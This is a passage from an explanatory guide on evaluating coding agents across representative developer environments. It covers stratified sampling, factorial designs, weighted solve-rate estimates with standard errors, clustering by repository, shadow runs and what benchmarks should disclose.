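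| Measurement | Result | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks, clean container, tests | 80% | – |
| Company tasks, clean container, tests | 76% | 4 points, from the tasks |
| Company tasks, developers' laptops, tests | 70% | 6 points, from the environment |
| Company tasks, developers' laptops, reviewers | 40% | 30 points, from human review |

In this example, fixing every laptop would recover at most about six points, while teaching the agent the company's coding conventions might recover many more. The company would need to use the same model version and harness throughout. It would also need to time its developers separately, because even the last row doesn't show whether the agent saves them any work.

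## How to choose environments that represent a group of developers

If a company tests agents on whichever of its developers' laptops are easy to borrow, those laptops will probably be newer and better maintained than average. Researchers who run trials in schools have a similar problem, because schools usually decide for themselves whether to take part. According to *Using Survey Data to Obtain More Representative Site Samples for Impact Studies* (2022), these trials tend to include districts that are larger, more urban and more disadvantaged than the national average. If a programme works better in such districts, the trial overstates its effect across the country.

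A company can choose more carefully in eight steps:

1. Name the decision and the target setting.
2. Count the environments in the target setting.
3. List the features most likely to change how well an agent does.
4. Sort the environments into strata, which are groups that are alike on those features.
5. Sample real environments from each stratum, or build copies of them.
6. Run every agent under comparison in every environment, on the same tasks wherever they make sense.
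7. Weight each stratum's result by its share of the company's work.
8. Compare the prediction with what happens in use.

### What to count

The decision affects which cases belong in the sample. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of a tool for fixing failing tests, which should be evaluated on a sample of actual failures, including hard ones that nobody resolved. Similarly, a company that runs agents only on build servers can leave laptops out of its sample.

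Each environment should be weighted by how much work developers do in it rather than by how many computers run it. Suppose half of a company's developers use Windows and start 10 agent sessions a week each, while the other half use Macs and start 30. Windows then accounts for half of the computers but only a quarter of the sessions. Session counts can also mislead, because the Windows developers may be avoiding the agent because it works badly there. If the company is deciding whether to buy a better agent, the number of code changes that developers make on each system may be a fairer weight.

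A company can get most of these counts from the software that manages its laptops, and a short script can record the shell, the proxy and whether the project's tests run before the agent acts. Builders of public benchmarks must rely on surveys. JetBrains' *Developer Ecosystem Survey 2025* (2025) weighted 24,534 responses by region, employment, programming language and use of JetBrains products. It then cut the share of JetBrains users by a tenth, because they may be more willing to respond, and still warns that some bias probably remains. The weighting doesn't include operating systems, so it corrects their shares only to the extent that they correlate with the features it does include.

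Five features with two values each already make 32 strata, many of them nearly empty, so it is best to keep only the features supported by good evidence. The experiments on setup, for instance, are strong evidence for including readiness.

A company that can test only three or four environments can choose the set closest to the rest. *Externally Valid Selection of Experimental Sites via the k-Median Problem* (2024) treats this as a standard optimisation problem, minimising the average distance from each environment in the population to the nearest one in the study. "Distance" should reflect only features that affect the agent, so a laptop's colour shouldn't count. *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) instead lets researchers name a change that worries them and choose environments that protect against the worst case of that change. This would suit a company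 that expects to lock down its laptops next year.

### Estimating an average or finding a cause

Suppose every Windows laptop in a company is behind a proxy and no Mac is. A random sample of laptops will have the same pattern, so it gives a good estimate of the average solve rate. But if agents do badly on the Windows laptops, nobody can tell whether the cause is Windows or the proxy.

A factorial design tests every combination of the chosen features, including Windows without the proxy and macOS with it. No developer in the company uses those two combinations, so they have no weight in the average, but testing them shows which feature causes the failures. An engineer needs that information to fix an agent. A manager choosing an agent needs results that represent the company's developers. If researchers publish the results for each combination separately, the manager can ignore the unused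 combinations and weight the rest by how many developers use them.

Researchers can cross models with harnesses in the same way, as *Pairing Matters* (2026) does by running every model it studies in every harness. Detecting small effects takes many runs, however. *Harness or Model?* (2026), which compared harnesses with the model fixed, was designed to detect only average differences of roughly 8 to 10 points or more.

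### Testing half of the combinations

Four features with two values each make 16 environments. An engineer can often learn enough by testing eight of them, an approach called a fractional design. The table uses a pattern that *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) illustrates with an experiment on a chemical product. The eight environments cover every combination of the first three features. Permissions are restricted when exactly one or all three of the other features have their difficult value (Windows, a proxy or missing packages). The solve rates in the table are invented.

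| | System | Network | Packages | Permissions | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Linux | Open | Installed | Full | 70% |
| 2 | Windows | Open | Installed | Restricted | 70% |
| 3 | Linux | Proxy | Installed | Restricted | 70% |
| 4 | Windows | Proxy | Installed | Full | 70% |
| 5 | Linux | Open | Missing | Restricted | 70% |
| 6 | Windows | Open | Missing | Full | 70% |
| 7 | Linux | Proxy | Missing | Full | 30% |
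| 8 | Windows | Proxy | Missing | Restricted | 30% |

Each feature value appears in four of the eight environments, so all eight results help estimate the effect of every feature. The proxy environments average 50% and the open ones 70%. Environments with missing packages also average 50%, and those with installed packages 70%. Windows and Linux both average 60%, as do full and restricted permissions.

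In this example, the agent fails when two difficulties combine and it has to download missing packages through a proxy. The engineer can't prove that from these eight results. In environments 1, 2, 7 and 8, network and packages are either both easy or both difficult, and so are operating system and permissions. An interaction between network and packages would therefore affect the results in the same way as one between operating system and permissions. The same problem arises with the other two ways of dividing the four features into pairs. The proxy and the missing packages are the more likely cause here, since the operating system and permissions make no difference by themselves, but the engineer would have to test the other eight environments to confirm it.

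Fractional designs also assume that the more complicated interactions are small, which NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)* calls a "sparsity of effects" assumption. This could easily be wrong for coding agents. Suppose the agent can make the package installer trust the proxy's certificate on Linux but not on Windows. Then only environment 8 falls to 30%. The environments with restricted permissions average 60% and those with full permissions average 70%, so the engineer would wrongly attribute the ten-point difference to permissions.

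Testing only a fraction of the combinations is riskier when there are few runs. NIST's example tests three features in four runs, which can't separate the effect of each feature from the interaction between the other two. Testing five features in 16 runs is much safer. The textbook chapter *Fractional factorial designs* shows that a well-chosen half of the 32 combinations separates the effects of all five features and all ten pairwise interactions, if interactions among three or more features are negligible.

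With 40 tasks in each environment, the eight-environment design takes 320 attempts and the full 16-environment design takes 640. The engineer could also spread 320 attempts over all 16 environments, with 20 tasks in each, and measure the effect of each feature about as precisely. Compared with that option, the eight-environment design saves only the work of building eight more environments, but building them may take more effort than running the attempts.

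### The weighted estimate and its error

Suppose a company does 50% of its work on Windows, 30% on macOS and 20% on Linux. It tests an agent on a different set of 100 tasks on each system.

| System | Share of work | Solve rate | Share × solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | 50% | 45% | 22.5% |
| macOS | 30% | 55% | 16.5% |
| Linux | 20% | 65% | 13.0% |
| All work | 100% | | 52.0% |

The estimated solve rate is 52%. Its standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, comes from the errors for the three systems:

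```
SE = √( Σ share² × p × (1 − p) / n )
   = √( 0.5² × 0.45 × 0.55 / 100
      + 0.3² × 0.55 × 0.45 / 100
      + 0.2² × 0.65 × 0.35 / 100 )
   = 0.031, or about 3 points
```

The true rate is therefore probably between 46% and 58%. A Linux benchmark alone would have said 65%.

The shares can be approximate. If Windows really accounted for 60% of the work and macOS for 20%, the estimate would fall by only one point. Dividing the 300 tasks in proportion to the work (150, 90 and 60) would reduce the standard error only from 3.1 to 2.8 points and leave fewer tasks for studying Linux.

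Running the same 100 tasks on all three systems is better for measuring the effect of the system, but running different tasks on each is better for estimating the average score. If shared tasks happen to be hard, all three scores are too low together. With a correlation of 0.5 between results on the same task, using shared tasks instead of different ones raises the standard error of the average from 3.1 to 4.1 points, but lowers the standard error of the gap between Windows and Linux from 6.9 to 4.9.

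Comparisons between agents should always use the same tasks, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends. If two agents' scores each have a standard error of 3.1 points, the difference between them has a standard error of 3.1 points when the agents share tasks and their results have a correlation of 0.5, compared with 4.3 points when each agent has its own tasks.

Running each task more than once reduces the standard error less than adding tasks does. In an idealised example from Miller, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, a second attempt at every question cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, while doubling the number of questions would halve it. Repeats alone could never cut it by more than two-thirds. They may still be the better choice for coding agents, because a new task with a working Windows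 environment takes so much work to build.

### Tasks from the same repository

The 3-point error assumes that each task is an independent draw. Tasks from one repository share its code, tests and build system, so an agent that fails one may well fail others. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the usual correction from survey research. With m tasks per repository and a correlation of r between them, the variance grows by this factor:

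```
design effect = 1 + r × (m − 1)
```

Suppose each system's 100 tasks come from ten repositories, with ten tasks from each, and r is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.8, so the standard error rises from 3.1 to 5.1 points and the plausible range becomes 42% to 62%. The 100 tasks give about as much precision as 36 independent ones. Doubling the number of tasks to 200 would reduce the standard error to 4.7 points if they came from the same ten repositories, or to 3.6 points if they came from twenty repositories with ten tasks each.

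The effect can be large. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller calculated a standard error of 1.34 points with this kind of correction and 0.44 without it. *GYROval* also notes that the usual methods understate the uncertainty when there are fewer than about 50 clusters. SWE-bench Verified has only 12 repositories. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) proposes a Bayesian model of the clusters for small samples like this one.

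Repositories don't always have to count as clusters, though. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) distinguishes benchmarks that would keep the same mix of repositories in a new version from benchmarks where random differences between repositories affect all the tasks in each one. A company that tests all its repositories can treat them as strata and weight them, because it hasn't sampled among them. Only the choice of tasks within each repository then adds error. The wider range from clustering applies if the company wants to predict results on projects it hasn't tested.

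### Rare environments where failures are expensive

Suppose 2% of a company's agent sessions run on machines that can reach the customer database. Even if the agent failed every task there, the company's average success rate of 52% would drop by only about one point. A proportional sample of 300 tasks would include about six from these machines, which is too few to reliably measure the agent's success rate there.

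The company should test many more tasks there than the 2% share suggests, using a disposable copy of the database, and then weight the results at 2% in the average. It should also report serious damage separately. If the agent does no damage in 100 sessions, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, or 300 incidents in 10,000 sessions. Testing can reveal such a danger, but ruling it out would take far more sessions, so the company also needs to restrict what the agent can access.

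People reading the logs should also look for different things here. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that when a coding agent might delete a database, a few confirmed cases are enough, so a search should above all avoid missing any. They also want the organisations that deploy agents to decide which failures matter most, because this varies by industry.

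### Private data, Windows and macOS

The most representative tasks come from developers' own sessions, which may contain customer data and passwords. Jarmak warns that removing this material may also remove the context that made a task difficult. Jarmak recommends getting explicit authority to collect the data, limiting access and storage, and recording who has seen each task. A company can keep the tasks on its own network and publish only the results for each stratum.

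A small private task set with weak tests may be less informative than a mature public benchmark, according to Jarmak. While auditing one company-scale benchmark, Jarmak submitted a fake agent that only repeated the instructions, and one grader gave it full marks. Any company can run this check on its own tasks in an afternoon.

Windows and macOS images are also harder to get than Linux ones. The containers in SWE-bench-Live run Windows Server, which lacks the security software and login rules of a company laptop. A virtual machine made from the disk image that the company installs on new laptops would be closer to what its developers use. For macOS, the company could use a virtual machine like the one in MacAgentBench, if Apple's licence permits it, or a few real Macs. An earlier benchmark needed 15 minutes per reset. At that rate, if 100 tasks were run three times each, the resets alone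 would take 75 hours on one Mac, or 7.5 hours on ten.

If the company can't test on macOS, it should report a range. In the example above, the agent solves between 35.5% and 65.5% of all the work, depending on how it does on the untested 30%. If the company instead dropped macOS without saying so and reweighted the rest, it would report 50.7%, and readers couldn't tell that this figure covers less of the work than the 52% does.

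### Checking the prediction in use

A shadow run gives the agent a copy of a real request and codebase while the developer does the work as usual. Nobody receives the agent's result, so a bad patch does no harm. The agent works on current tasks in a real environment, but it can't ask the developer anything and must not touch live services.

If 100 shadow runs gave a solve rate of 44%, the company couldn't yet reject its prediction of 52%, because the eight-point difference has a standard error of nearly six points. The company should compare results for each stratum before changing anything, since a large drop on Windows alone would be more informative than the overall figure.

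An A/B test randomly assigns developers or tasks to one of two agents and compares merged changes, time or cost. It measures what developers gain, and because everyone has an agent, it avoids the problem METR had with developers who refused to work without AI. It takes longer than a shadow run, and a bad agent wastes developers' time.

User ratings are a poor substitute because people respond mostly when something has broken. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites a deployed language model whose estimated quality was 34% based on raw feedback and 83% after correction. The correction also relies on strata, estimating quality within each group and weighting the groups by their true sizes.

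When the prediction and the result differ, reading the agents' logs can help explain why. Kirgis and colleagues read logs from the airline tasks in τ-bench and found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. Without those tasks, the average chance that an agent would succeed on all five of five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. If a company had seen agents do better in use than on the benchmark, it might have credited its own environment for a difference caused by these errors. Language models can do much of the reading, but people should check the models' labels on logs that weren't used to write the models' instructions.

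### Refreshing the sample

A sample goes out of date when a company changes its laptops, network or codebase. Jarmak suggests reporting results on recent tasks as the current estimate, and adding results on a fixed set of tasks if readers need to see a trend.

If the tasks and the agent change at the same time, it is impossible to tell how much of the change in score comes from each. One extra run, of the old agent on the new tasks, separates the two effects. Suppose the old agent solved 52% of last year's tasks and a new agent solves 58% of this year's. If the old agent solves 56% of this year's tasks, only two of the six points come from the new agent.

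### What to disclose

Gorinova and colleagues want leaderboards to require each entry to report the model, the harness version, the task version and a hash of the environment. The hash is a short code that changes if anything in the environment does. They also want at least one comparison that changes something other than the model. *Build-and-Find* (2026) already stores a similar record for every run, including hashes of the prompt and the environment.

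A hash shows whether two environments are identical but not what they contain, so readers also need a description. The harness's name isn't enough either, since the large difference that Lewis measured was between two configurations of one harness. A useful disclosure would cover:

| Item | Details |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and reasoning effort |
| Harness | Version, settings, extensions and instruction files |
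| Environment | Operating system, shell, tools, network, permissions, hardware, and whether the project ran at the start |
| Tasks | Version, repositories and reasons for exclusion |
| Limits | Time, steps, tokens and spending |
| Help | Whether a person, a model or nobody answered the agent's questions |
| Runs | Attempts per task, and runs discarded with reasons |
| Results | Solve rate and standard error for each environment, and any weights |

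The row on help comes from *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), which treats help as one of five things that can differ between experiments.

Results for each environment are the most valuable ones to publish, because readers can put their own shares of each environment into the transport formula. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes that benchmarks also publish scores weighted for a few typical deployments, and a measure of spread. Publishers should fix those weights before seeing the results, or they could choose ones that favour a particular agent. The weights may not affect the ranking of agents much. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) applied three sets of weights to language models' answers to exam questions, and the scores changed but the ranking didn't.

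### The case for clean containers

Clean Linux containers are still worth using because varied environments cost more and make benchmarks harder to run. With clean containers, other researchers can repeat the result, and anyone can start hundreds of copies cheaply. Every agent faces the same conditions, and an engineer investigating a failure has far fewer possible causes to consider. Terminal-Bench 3.0 also saves the agent's output and grades it in a second container, so its maintainers can correct a test without running the agent again.

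Most of these benefits come from freezing the environment, though, and a messy environment can be frozen too. DuMateBench built containers with missing packages, network faults and clutter. A benchmark could likewise start every agent from the same saved Windows image with an old compiler and a proxy.

Testing agents under identical conditions can also favor some of them. An agent tuned for Bash has an advantage in a Linux container, so the comparison is fair only for people who will use the agents in similar conditions.

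The arguments against varied environments based on maintenance and diagnosis are stronger. Every additional environment needs maintenance, and Buchanan and colleagues found that even Terminal-Bench's environments drift after release as their external dependencies change. Also, when an agent fails on a cluttered laptop, we can't tell whether it would have failed in a clean container unless we run the same task there. Varied environments are therefore much more useful alongside clean containers than in place of them.

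### A fixed core with varied environments

A benchmark could run every agent on 100 core tasks in a clean Linux container, then repeat 40 of them in the other seven environments of the fractional design. This takes 380 attempts per agent, instead of the 800 needed to run all 100 tasks in all eight environments. The core score allows comparisons over time and between laboratories, while the 40 repeated tasks show how much each agent's score drops in the other environments.

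Forty tasks are too few to measure performance precisely in any single environment. If results on the same task have a correlation of 0.5 across environments, the estimated drop from the clean container to one other environment has a standard error of about eight percentage points. The estimated effect of one feature, such as the proxy, uses results from all eight environments, so its standard error is only about four points. Readers could therefore learn which features hurt an agent most, but a company that needs its own solve rate would still have to add tasks from its own strata.

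The maintainers could replace some of the varied environments each year as developers' machines change, and change the core only when a task is faulty or too easy. Terminal-Bench 4.0 removes a task once every model in the latest generation, including the smaller ones, solves it five times out of five. These tasks no longer distinguish between agents in a clean container, but they would be ideal for the varied environments. If an agent always solves a task in the container but fails it on Windows behind a proxy, the environment almost certainly caused the failure. The supply of these tasks is growing quickly, since the best models already solve over 99% of SWE-Bench Pro V2.
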